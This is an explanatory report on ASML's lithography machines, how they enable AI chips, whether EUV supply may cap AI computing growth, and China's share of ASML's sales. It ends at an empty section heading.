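# ASML's lithography machines and the US–China competition in AI

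## What lithography machines do and why AI chips depend on them

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon. It was founded in 1984, builds its machines mainly in Veldhoven and employs more than 44,000 people. It is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers use for the finest layers of the most advanced chips. It competes with two Japanese companies in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chipmakers need both types to make the leading AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Because the US government treats China's access to these chips as a security matter, ASML's exports have become part of the competition between the two countries. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and it needs a licence to export its more capable DUV machines.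 A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop most of its remaining sales to China.

### From wafer to chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. In a chip factory, or fab, the chipmaker forms transistors (tiny electronic switches) on the wafer's surface, then adds the wiring that connects them, one patterned layer on top of another. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*.

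Every layer goes through much the same steps, which are listed in ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The fab first deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, then coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist, which the fab then bakes and develops. With the more common type, positive resist, light makes the exposed areas soluble, so the developer washes them away and leaves open channels (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). Reactive gases then etch the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. The fab may also bombard the wafer with ions to change how well parts of the silicon conduct. Finally, it strips the remaining resist and starts the next layer. Finishing a wafer takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

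Lithography is an especially important step because it sets the size of the smallest feature and therefore how many transistors fit on a chip. It must also align each pattern with the one beneath to within a few nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). A line that misses its contact can ruin the chip and lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

### Inside the scanner

A lithography machine, or scanner, combines a light source, a mask, projection optics and a stage that carries the wafer. The mask is a plate that holds the pattern for one layer, usually at four times its final size. Light passes through the mask, or in EUV machines reflects off it, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist.

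The machine projects only a narrow strip of the pattern onto the wafer at any moment. The mask moves through a slit of light while the wafer moves the opposite way, so the image builds up from one end to the other, which is why the machine is called a scanner. It then shifts the wafer and prints the same pattern on the next patch, almost 100 times per wafer. Each patch is called an exposure field, and on ASML's standard EUV machines it measures at most 26 by 33 mm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*. Designers of AI chips run into this limit because a chip larger than the field cannot be printed in a single exposure.

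The machine's moving parts must be fast as well as precise, because a fab recovers the machine's price through the wafers it processes. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* lists a rate of more than 275 wafers an hour for the fastest models. The wafer accelerates at 5 g, while the mask, which has farther to travel, accelerates at 15 g in the opposite direction, and the two must stay synchronized to the nanometre. Each machine holds two wafers at once, so sensors can map the surface of one while the other is exposed to the light.

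### The resolution formula

Engineers measure the fineness of a pattern by its half-pitch. In a row of parallel lines with equal gaps, the pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and the half-pitch is the width of a single line. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

**smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture**

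Shorter wavelengths brought the largest gains. ASML's first machines used blue light of 436 nm from mercury lamps and printed features of about 1,000 nm. According to ASML's *Light & lasers*, later machines used 365 nm light (the "i-line") from the same kind of lamp, then lasers at 248 nm and 193 nm (together called DUV), and finally 13.5 nm light (EUV).

Numerical aperture (NA) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. A wider cone carries finer detail. In air the NA cannot exceed 1, and by the early 2000s this limit was holding DUV back. In 2003 ASML responded with immersion, which places a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Light leaving the lens bends less sharply into water than it would into air. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives an NA of 1.35 for immersion machines. EUV machines have much lower apertures, 0.33 in the standard generation (low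 NA) and 0.55 in the newest (High NA), but they print finer detail because their wavelength is 14 times shorter.

The remaining term, k1, is a unitless number that accounts for everything else: the angle and shape of the illumination, the design of the mask and the behaviour of the resist. ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives k1's physical limit as 0.25. This limit comes from diffraction. Fine parallel lines on a mask split light into separate beams, which spread farther apart as the lines get finer. The optics must catch at least two neighbouring beams to recreate the lines, because a single beam produces an even glow with no pattern. The best arrangement tilts the illumination so that one beam enters at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge. The finest pitch that fits is then wavelength / (2 × NA), and half of that pitch is 0.25 × wavelength / NA.

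The table below gives results for typical working values. The last column shows what each type could reach if engineers pushed k1 to its limit.

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k1 | Smallest half-pitch (nm) | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 | 36 |
| Low NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 | 10 |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 8 | 6 |

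Immersion DUV machines are close to the limit of how fine a line they can print in a single exposure. ASML rates its NXT:1950i immersion machine at 38 nm, which is about 2 nm above the limit and corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes two techniques that helped bring the machines this close. The illuminator in current DUV machines contains 4,000 small mirrors that can form a beam of almost any shape, and chipmakers deliberately distort the mask so that the blurred image comes out right. To get finer lines from immersion machines, chipmakers have to build up a single layer through several exposures or etching steps. China's AI chips depend on this method, known as multi-patterning.

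### What "7 nm" means

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a length such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 2 nm, but these lengths are smaller than the resolution the formula gives for a single exposure. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* recommends that machine, its current low NA model, for volume production of "2 nm" logic chips. Low NA EUV resolves 13 nm in a single exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The same article cites the analysis firm TechInsights' finding that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made a "7 nm" phone processor for Huawei with DUV machines, which resolve about 40 nm at best in a single exposure.

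Names such as "7 nm" are useful shorthand for generations of chipmaking processes. A smaller number means a later process with more densely packed transistors. The names once referred to a real dimension, but now a 7 nm chip need not have any feature that measures 7 nm, and one company's 7 nm process may differ from another's. You also can't tell from the name which machine printed the chip.

### What an AI accelerator needs

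An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's Blackwell is a package of several chips. Logic dies, each cut from a wafer, do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data, and fine wiring underneath connects the parts. The logic dies, memory and wiring each have different lithography requirements.

The logic die is the hardest to print. Its transistors and lowest layers of wiring have the smallest features, and the leading fabs print these with EUV. One EUV exposure can replace several DUV exposures, which saves masks and process steps and tends to raise yield. The upper layers are coarser, so DUV suffices for them. DUV machines print most layers in chips generally, according to ASML, and fabs use its immersion DUV and EUV machines on the same wafer. A fab needs DUV machines to finish a chip but can manage without EUV, as SMIC does, by using more time and process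 steps. EUV is therefore a large economic advantage in making AI chips, but its absence does not by itself rule them out.

Accelerator designers also want very large dies, but the standard exposure field of 26 by 33 mm limits each die to 858 square millimetres. Nvidia exceeded that area with Blackwell by joining two large dies in one package. High NA machines have mirrors that magnify unequally in the two directions, which halves the field, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*. A die that fills the standard field would therefore need two High NA exposures stitched together. In September 2026 Samsung joined an initiative to double the width of masks from 6 to 12 inches, which ASML (2026) expects to remove the need for stitching. Intel and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) also back the change, and Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial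 chipmaking change* (2026) reports that it could raise output on High NA machines by 40 per cent.

Low NA EUV and immersion DUV machines determine the supply of AI logic today, and High NA hardly matters for the accelerators now on sale. In July 2026, Intel became the first company to ship a logic chip made in volume with High NA, but used it only for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake PC processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). TSMC, which makes Nvidia's accelerators, plans to adopt High NA in 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

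HBM consists of stacked dies of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers. DRAM makers long relied on DUV, but they have been moving their most critical layers to EUV as the cost of each exposure falls. In ASML's 2025 report, chief executive Christophe Fouquet singled out DRAM for the pace of that shift. Samsung intends to use High NA for DRAM by 2028. AI systems need far more DRAM than conventional computers do, so a shortage of scanners can limit accelerator production by restricting the supply of memory as well as logic chips.

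Packaging is the least demanding of the three. The wiring between dies is much coarser than the wiring inside them, so 365 nm light, which lithography used before DUV, can print much of it. ASML shipped its first scanner for this work, the XT:260, in 2025. It shrinks the mask pattern by a factor of two instead of four, so each exposure covers a larger area. Packaging capacity can still run short, but a lack of EUV or immersion machines is not the cause.

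### Who makes the machines and who buys them

In DUV, ASML competes with two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon. Of the two, only Nikon makes immersion machines, so buyers of these machines have two established suppliers, ASML and Nikon, and Japanese export policy matters alongside Dutch policy. ASML reports that a weak yen increases price competition. It also lists as a risk new competitors that pursue national self-sufficiency, a description that fits the Chinese companies now trying to build scanners.

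ASML sells its lithography machines to companies that own fabs. Nvidia has no fabs, so it designs accelerators and pays TSMC to make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest purchaser of low NA EUV machines. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC could take 38 of the 88 that ASML may deliver in 2027 (Lapedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). In South Korea, SK hynix buys machines to make memory chips, and Samsung buys them for both memory and logic. Intel is the main American customer named in ASML's High NA plans. Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC buy only DUV machines. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan accounted for 32 per cent of ASML's machine sales, South Korea for 31, China for 23 and the United States for 13, according to Tom's Hardware. Because so few companies run leading fabs, two customers accounted for 38 per cent of ASML's total revenue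 in 2025.

### Why ASML has no rival in EUV

EUV light is difficult to make and to steer. No lamp or laser emits it directly at the power a fab needs. ASML's source shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide, through a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a second, stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits 13.5 nm light. This happens 50,000 times a second. The pulses come from a carbon dioxide laser system built by Trumpf, a German machine and laser maker. Trumpf says its amplifier strengthens each pulse more than 10,000 times, up to a power of 40 kilowatts.

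Most materials, including glass, absorb EUV light, so ASML's machines guide it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers whose reflections add up, and is polished to within less than the thickness of an atom. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Those for High NA machines are about twice as large and ten times as heavy as earlier ones, and Zeiss checks their surfaces in a vacuum chamber with a measuring device that weighs about 150 tons. A competitor would have to develop both the mirrors and the tools to measure them.

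A competitor could not simply buy these optics either. Zeiss is ASML's sole supplier of optics under an exclusive arrangement, and only its sites at Oberkochen and Wetzlar can assemble the optical columns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). The two companies depend on each other. ASML warns investors that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines it can build, and that it would in effect have no business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen, and van Gerven's *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (2026) reports that it is confident it can expand further if needed. But van Gerven notes that Zeiss has held up scanner production before, and more floor space will not shorten the months it takes to polish and measure EUV mirrors.

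ASML buys roughly 80 per cent of the materials and parts in its products. Much of its own contribution is making them work together in a factory that runs day and night. ASML introduced its NXE line of EUV machines in 2013, but it took until 2018 to ship the first model meant for high-volume production. It now spends €4.7 billion a year on research and development across all its products. A new entrant would have to spend similar amounts for years before its first sale, then persuade one of a handful of chipmakers to risk a leading fab on an unproven machine. Few private investors would accept those terms, but a government that cannot buy EUV machines might.

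ASML's prices reflect the lack of an alternative. Early EUV machines in the NXE line sold for roughly €100 million to €120 million, later ones sold for €140 million to €170 million, and High NA machines cost more than €350 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*. The current low NA price has to be estimated from sales. In 2025 ASML took in €11.6 billion for 48 EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. That is an average of about €240 million, but four of the machines were High NA. If those cost €350 million each, the other 44 averaged around €230 million.

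Immersion DUV machines are much cheaper, though ASML's quarterly totals give only a range for their average price. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €4.3 billion from 104 DUV and i-line machines, an average of €41 million each. The 45 immersion machines were the most capable of these, so they must have averaged more than €41 million. They cannot have averaged more than €96 million, which would be their average price if they had brought in all €4.3 billion.

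ASML has since agreed with its main customers on new pricing that ties a machine's price more closely to what it earns for its owner. The effect will begin to show in 2027 and be complete from 2028.

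## How AI spending becomes orders for lithography machines

Money spent on AI reaches ASML through a chain of other companies. Cloud companies and AI developers build data centres and fill them with accelerators. Nvidia and other accelerator designers order logic wafers from TSMC and memory from SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. When demand rises, these manufacturers first use the capacity they already have and order new tools, including scanners, later, as *FinanceHarness* (2026) explains in a survey of AI suppliers.

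### From data centres to wafers

Chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), so a large part of each new data centre's budget goes to the companies that design and make them. In a podcast interview in March 2026, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put Amazon's capital spending for the year at $200 billion and Google's at $180 billion. He estimated that about 30 per cent of the largest technology companies' spending goes on memory alone.

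The industry measures AI data centres by the electrical power they draw. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Patel estimates that a 1 GW data centre costs about $50 billion. Filling it with Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.

Designers have to reserve those wafers well in advance. Patel says Nvidia secured most of TSMC's 3 nm supply by placing large, non-cancellable orders early. Google sharply raised its own requests in the second half of 2025, and TSMC replied that it could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026 and would work on increasing supply for 2027. TSMC could not make many more wafers without more fabs and scanners.

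### Counting the machines

The number of scanners that a fab needs follows from a simple formula:

**machines = wafers per year × exposures per wafer / (wafers per hour × productive hours per year)**

Planners apply it separately to each type of machine, because EUV and DUV scanners print different layers. For EUV at a leading logic fab, Patel's interview supplies all the inputs. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, of which 20 use EUV. A scanner exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 per cent of the time, or 7,884 hours a year. A fab that makes the 55,000 logic wafers for one gigawatt of Rubin in a year therefore needs:

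55,000 × 20 / (75 × 7,884) = 1.9 EUV machines

At the same rates, a fab making 20,000 wafers a month would need about eight.

The 5 nm wafers and the memory bring the total for one gigawatt to about 2 million EUV exposures, or a year's work for 3.4 machines. Patel rounds this to three and a half. The same machines can supply chips for another gigawatt the next year, so the ratio gives the AI capacity that the world's scanners can add each year, not the total that can exist.

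Scanners are a tiny part of the cost of a data centre. Patel prices them at $300 million to $400 million each, so three and a half would cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4 per cent of the $50 billion data centre. ASML seems to have earned an average of roughly €230 million for a low NA machine in 2025, which would lower the bill to about €0.8 billion, and the machines go on working for years. Higher scanner prices would therefore hardly discourage anyone from building a data centre, though a shortage of scanners could delay one.

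The least certain input is the machines' speed. ASML rates its current low NA model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. Some gap is expected because the rating assumes a fixed dose of light, while many layers need a higher dose, and older scanners are slower. But if every machine did reach 230, one gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines. The true ratio is probably between 1.1 and 3.5 machines per gigawatt, and forecasts of how much EUV limits AI depend heavily on which value they use.

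### Why memory needs more EUV

ASML expects its machine sales to memory makers to rise by about 75 per cent in 2026, and its sales to makers of advanced logic chips to rise by about 25 per cent. DRAM makers are processing more wafers and each wafer needs more exposures, so both terms in the formula's numerator are growing for memory.

HBM accounts for much of the growth in wafers. It stores only a quarter to a third as many bits per area of wafer as ordinary DRAM, partly because the vertical connections through the stack take up space. Designers accept this because HBM delivers data much faster. In Patel's comparison, one stack of HBM4, the version used with Rubin, has 2,048 data lines that each carry about 10 billion bits a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second in total. Ordinary DDR5 memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge, where space for connections is scarce, delivers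 at most about 0.13 terabytes a second. An accelerator with the slower memory would spend much of its time waiting for data.

The rise in exposures comes from newer DRAM processes, in which a single EUV exposure increasingly replaces multi-patterning because it costs less. On ASML's July call with analysts, executives said the two fastest-expanding generations, 1b and 1c, use more EUV layers and more immersion layers than their predecessors, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call. They added that the DRAM inside HBM is technically the same as other DRAM. HBM needs more EUV because it uses more wafers and because memory makers are moving those wafers to the newer processes, but stacking the dies does not in itself require more EUV layers.

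Patel's figures also imply that memory accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the EUV exposures needed for each gigawatt of AI data centre. The 3 nm wafers take 1.1 million of the 2 million exposures and the 5 nm wafers can add little more than 100,000, which leaves about 800,000 for DRAM. Each DRAM wafer needs only about five exposures, compared with 20 for a 3 nm logic wafer, but there are three times as many DRAM wafers.

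Memory makers were slow to prepare for this. They lost money in 2023 and built few fabs around that time. By April 2026, they were telling ASML that they had sold out for the year (ASML, 2026). A new memory fab takes about two years to build, and Patel does not expect much new space for machines until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that makes older types of chip.

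### ASML's order book in 2026

In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below 2025 sales, which came to €32.7 billion. It ended 2025 with a backlog of €38.8 billion, more than a year's sales. In April, ASML (2026) forecast 2026 sales of €36 billion to €40 billion. It raised the range to €43 billion to €45 billion in July and narrowed it to €44 billion to €45 billion in October. The midpoint of that last range is 36 per cent above 2025 sales.

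ASML's third-quarter sales were a record €11.7 billion and its net income was €4.96 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). About €510 million of the profit came from a higher valuation of ASML's stake in the French AI developer Mistral, Tom's Hardware noted. Machines brought in €8.4 billion of the sales, 54 per cent of it from makers of logic chips and 46 per cent from makers of memory chips. Servicing and upgrades brought in the other €3.3 billion.

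Much of the year's total still depends on the fourth quarter, for which ASML forecasts sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion. Even the low end would be more than a fifth above the third-quarter record. For the full year, the company expects revenue to grow by more than 45 per cent for EUV machines, about 25 per cent for its other machines (including DUV scanners and inspection equipment), and over 30 per cent for servicing and upgrades. China should account for about 20 per cent of total sales.

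Customers are now ordering unusually far ahead. By July, ASML had nearly all the low NA orders it needed to fill its planned 2027 output, and it had received a large number for 2028. In October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that customers were also interested in placing orders for 2029 and 2030, though such interest does not commit them to buy. Outsiders cannot tell how much of its 2028 output ASML has sold, because finance chief Roger Dassen declined to give analysts the figure in July and said that the company does not share its order intake.

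### How quickly ASML can expand

ASML (2026) set out its capacity plans with its second-quarter results. The table converts the planned percentage increases into machines.

| Year | Low NA EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | about 130 | Shipped |
| 2026 | about 65 | about 130 | Expected shipments |
| 2027 | about 85 | about 170 | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | about 220 | Under study |

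By October ASML had concluded that these numbers would not fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028, and it began looking for further increases for 2028. It may be able to produce perhaps a dozen more EUV machines that year, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

Wafer capacity is growing faster than the number of machines, because the machines are also getting faster. ASML plans to ship 30 per cent more EUV machines in 2027 than in 2026. Dassen told analysts that the 2027 machines would add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments, because ASML will have stopped selling its slowest current model. A new model due in early 2027 will expose up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230.

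Raising output takes a long time because so many specialised parts have to arrive together. The light source comes from San Diego and the stage that moves the mask from Connecticut, while European factories supply the wafer stage and the optics. Patel says each machine has about 18 mirrors, so building 110 machines a year would require almost 2,000, and the people who polish and coat them need long training. ASML builds and tests each machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in sections, then reassembles and tests it again, which takes months.

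If ASML underestimates demand, it can end up with too few machines to sell, as happened with its immersion machines. In 2025 it expected lower demand and had Zeiss prepare optics for far fewer of them than customers turned out to want. As a result, output was weak in the first half of 2026, and ASML had to speed up production again just to match the previous year's total.

In Patel's view, the limit now lies with the suppliers, above all the makers of the light source and the optics, which he thinks have not tried to expand on the scale that AI would require. Fouquet told investors in October that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor. He has an interest in reassuring them, but he also knows the suppliers' plans better than an outsider does. If he is right, the limit is ASML's own assembly work. All the increases in the table rely on better use of the existing clean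 rooms, the dust-free halls where ASML builds its machines. The first phase of its new site in Eindhoven will not open until 2029, so until then the company has to raise output mainly by assembling each machine faster.

Chipmakers can also get more from the scanners they already own by buying ASML upgrades that let each machine expose more wafers per hour. Many upgrades are largely software, so they take effect quickly and interrupt production only briefly, ASML's executives explained in a July video interview (ASML, 2026). Upgrades also need no extra floor space, which matters to a memory maker whose next fab is two years away. Patel estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines before this year's deliveries. If upgrades made all of them 10 per cent faster, the gain would equal 25 to 30 new machines, or close to half of ASML's low NA output for 2026. Strong demand for upgrades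 lifted the company's third-quarter revenue from servicing and upgrades about €400 million above its forecast.

### Will EUV supply cap AI computing power?

Patel argues that ASML will be the tightest limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029, because companies can add data centres and power plants faster than ASML can add scanners. He expects about 700 EUV machines to be in use by the end of the decade. If they were used only to make chips for data centres, they could supply 200 GW of new data centres a year, at three and a half machines per gigawatt.

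Patel's 700 machines will also make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers, so AI will get only a share of their output. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about 180 machines, or a quarter of the total. That leaves enough machines for one company to reach a target this ambitious, but not for several to do so.

Part of this forecast is already out of date. In March, Patel thought even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. By July, ASML was studying an output of 110 in 2028. The faster expansion would have a limited effect on the total number of machines, because each year's output is small compared with the number already in use. If ASML follows its plan and then stays at 110 a year, chipmakers will have roughly 730 to 780 machines at the end of 2030, at most 11 per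 cent more than Patel assumed.

Enverus, an energy research firm, estimates that AI took 20 to 25 per cent of the world's EUV exposures in 2025 and will take about 30 per cent by 2030. Combining that share with Patel's ratio and ASML's plans gives a rough test of the claim. Under those plans, an average of about 490 EUV machines would be in use between 2026 and 2030. If 30 per cent of their time went to AI, they could supply chips for about 210 GW over the five years (490 × 0.3 × 5 / 3.5).

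Published forecasts of AI computing in 2030 fall on both sides of that number. Bain's *Technology Report* estimates that the world's computing needs could reach 200 GW, which EUV supply would roughly allow. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI computing would reach 435 GW, about twice what EUV supply would allow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* started from that prediction but assumed slower growth, mainly because of EUV constraints.

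The result depends on the assumed speed of 75 wafers an hour. At the rated 230, the same machines could supply more than 600 GW, and EUV would not constrain even the highest of these forecasts. Patel acknowledges that his estimate leaves out future gains in speed. For 2030, Enverus's own base case is only 25 GW of AI chips produced, with a range of 18 to 35 GW, while Patel's ratio would give about 60 GW from 30 per cent of 700 machines. With two published estimates so far apart, any precise ceiling is hard to defend.

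A limit on power would not fix the amount of computing either, because each generation of accelerators does more work per watt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that trends in chip production could allow a single AI system to be trained by 2030 with 100,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At current growth rates, training would require only 10,000 times as much by then. Part of the reason is that one company can claim a large share of the world's AI chips, so the largest training runs can keep growing even when chips are scarce overall.

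Other parts of the chain may run short before EUV does. A course page from Stanford MSE435 lists energy capacity as the current bottleneck because it grows by 15 per cent a year while chip production grows by 45 per cent. But which part runs short first also depends on how much spare capacity each has to begin with. According to the safety report, power will probably not stop the growth of AI computing before 2030, since American companies are building enough for training runs of about 10 GW. Patel agrees that power is the easier problem. Turbines and power lines are simpler to make than scanners, and Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months.

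According to Enverus, packaging is the main near-term bottleneck. Patel thinks the industry can expand it relatively fast, because joining finished chips is much simpler than making them. For 2026 and 2027 he is more worried about a shortage of clean-room space in fabs, especially for memory. Chipmakers need that space to install scanners.

ASML's October announcement suggests that the shortage is moving to scanners sooner than Patel expected. If chipmakers had no space to install more machines, they would have little reason to ask for more in 2027 than ASML can build. Han Dieperink, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Aureus, which owns ASML shares, told Khaleej Times that ASML "is now the bottleneck".

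Chipmakers have ways around a shortage. They can take capacity from phones and PCs, although Patel thinks they have already moved most of what they can in logic chips, where Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer. They could also make accelerators with older processes that need no EUV, but those chips would perform much worse. DRAM makers hope to start stacking memory cells in layers around 2030, which would yield many more bits from each EUV exposure. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Patel's, that EUV supply will probably slow the growth of AI computing in the late 2020s. Nobody can yet say where the limit will be, and it will rise as the machines get faster.

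### Could the orders outrun demand?

ASML and its customers are planning for years of shortage, but the chip industry has misjudged demand before. The memory makers now rushing to build fabs were losing money three years ago. Shortages can also exaggerate demand. A chipmaker that fears a long queue has reason to ask for more machines than it needs, and its customers have the same reason to ask for too many chips. If AI spending slowed, all of them would cut back at about the same time. Because ASML is at the end of the chain, its orders could fall much faster than AI spending.

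ASML's shares traded at more than 45 times expected earnings in June 2026 but only about 30 times by mid-October, even though analysts had raised their earnings estimates. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, attributes the fall mainly to doubts about the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029, given the difficulty of financing AI projects and limits on data centres such as the supply of power. Some also doubt that AI infrastructure will ever earn enough to justify its cost. The shares also fell on similar fears in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it had trained cheaply.

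The main reply is that customers have committed further ahead than usual. Fouquet says that logic and memory makers have the confidence to build because they are signing long-term agreements with the companies that buy their chips. Patel reports that Nvidia has about $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory suppliers in March. ASML now asks for sizeable down payments on orders, which makes customers less likely to cancel or to order machines they do not need.

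Anthropic's revenue is also evidence of demand from people who use AI. In March, Patel put the annualised revenue of the company, which develops the Claude models, at $20 billion, including $6 billion added in February. He said a lack of computing power was limiting its growth. He also estimated that serving Anthropic's customers relied on about $50 billion of earlier investment by other companies, so revenue has to keep rising quickly to justify what the industry is building now.

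Long-term contracts make a sudden collapse in orders less likely, but the final customers may still be unable to pay. Each contract in the chain depends on the next, and the last ones depend on AI developers and cloud companies that are spending ahead of their income. The commitments are firmest for 2027, for which ASML has already sold nearly all the EUV machines it first planned to build, and weakest for 2029 and 2030. If demand fell short, the contracts would largely determine who took the loss. The scanners would remain in the fabs, where they can print chips for ten years or more.

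## What China buys from ASML

China was ASML's largest market in both 2024 and 2025, even though it cannot buy EUV machines. It spent €9.5 billion with the company in 2025, compared with €8.3 billion for Taiwan and €8.2 billion for South Korea, according to ASML's annual accounts (2025). Most of the money went on DUV machines, and the rest on measuring equipment, servicing and upgrades.

### China's share of ASML's sales

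ASML publishes two sets of figures for China. Net system sales cover only equipment, meaning scanners and the tools that measure and inspect wafers. Total net sales also include servicing and upgrades. China's share of net system sales is higher than its share of total net sales because it buys many machines but relatively little servicing.

| Year | Share of net system sales | Share of total net sales | Total net sales to China |
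|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14–15% | about 14% (estimate) | about €3 billion (estimate) |
| 2023 | 29% | 26.3% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | about 40% | 36.1% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 | 23% in the third quarter | about 20% (forecast) | about €9 billion (forecast) |

The total net sales figures for 2023 to 2025 come from ASML's accounts. TrendForce puts China's share of net system sales at 14 per cent for 2022 and Counterpoint Research puts it at 15 per cent, while both put it at 29 per cent for 2023. The 2024 figure comes from Hindustan Times (2026). The estimates for 2022 assume that China's share of servicing was about the same as its share of machines.

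China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2025, but news reports often give that figure as its share of total sales. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) both make this mistake. ASML's total sales were €32.7 billion, and 33 per cent of that is €10.8 billion, which is €1.3 billion more than the sales to China recorded in ASML's accounts.

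ASML reports total net sales by where the customer's facilities are and system sales by where it ships the machine, according to *ASML Q3 2025 slides* (2025). A machine for a foreign company's fab in China therefore counts as a sale to China.

### Why the share is falling faster than the sales

China's share of total net sales is set to fall by almost a third in 2026, but its spending will fall much less:

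2025: 29.1% × €32.7 billion = €9.5 billion

2026: 20% × €44–45 billion = €8.8–9.0 billion

That is a drop of 5 to 8 per cent. The share falls mainly because ASML's sales to the rest of the world are growing by more than 50 per cent, from about €23 billion to nearly €36 billion.

ASML had expected a steeper fall. In October 2025 it warned that its Chinese sales would decline significantly in 2026. In January it forecast that China would account for around 20 per cent of the year's sales, in line with its share of the order backlog (MarketBeat, 2026). ASML then expected total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, which implied €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion from China. It has since raised the total but kept China's share at 20 per cent, so expected Chinese sales have grown by about €1.6 billion at the midpoint.

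Reports differ on what the 20 per cent refers to. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) describes it as a share of total sales, and Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) as a share of revenue from machines. If it is a share of machine revenue, China would buy about €6.8 billion of equipment in 2026. If its spending on servicing and upgrades stayed level, its total spending would be about €8.2 billion, 14 per cent less than in 2025. In percentage terms, sales to China would still fall less than half as much as its share.

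Shares for a single quarter are even less reliable, because the timing of a few dozen expensive machines can change them a lot. China's share rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, according to Caixin. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025) reports that it was 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 and 42 per cent a year later. By the third quarter of 2026 it had dropped to 23 per cent, but the value of the equipment fell only from about €2.3 billion to €1.9 billion.

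### The buying surge of 2023 and 2024

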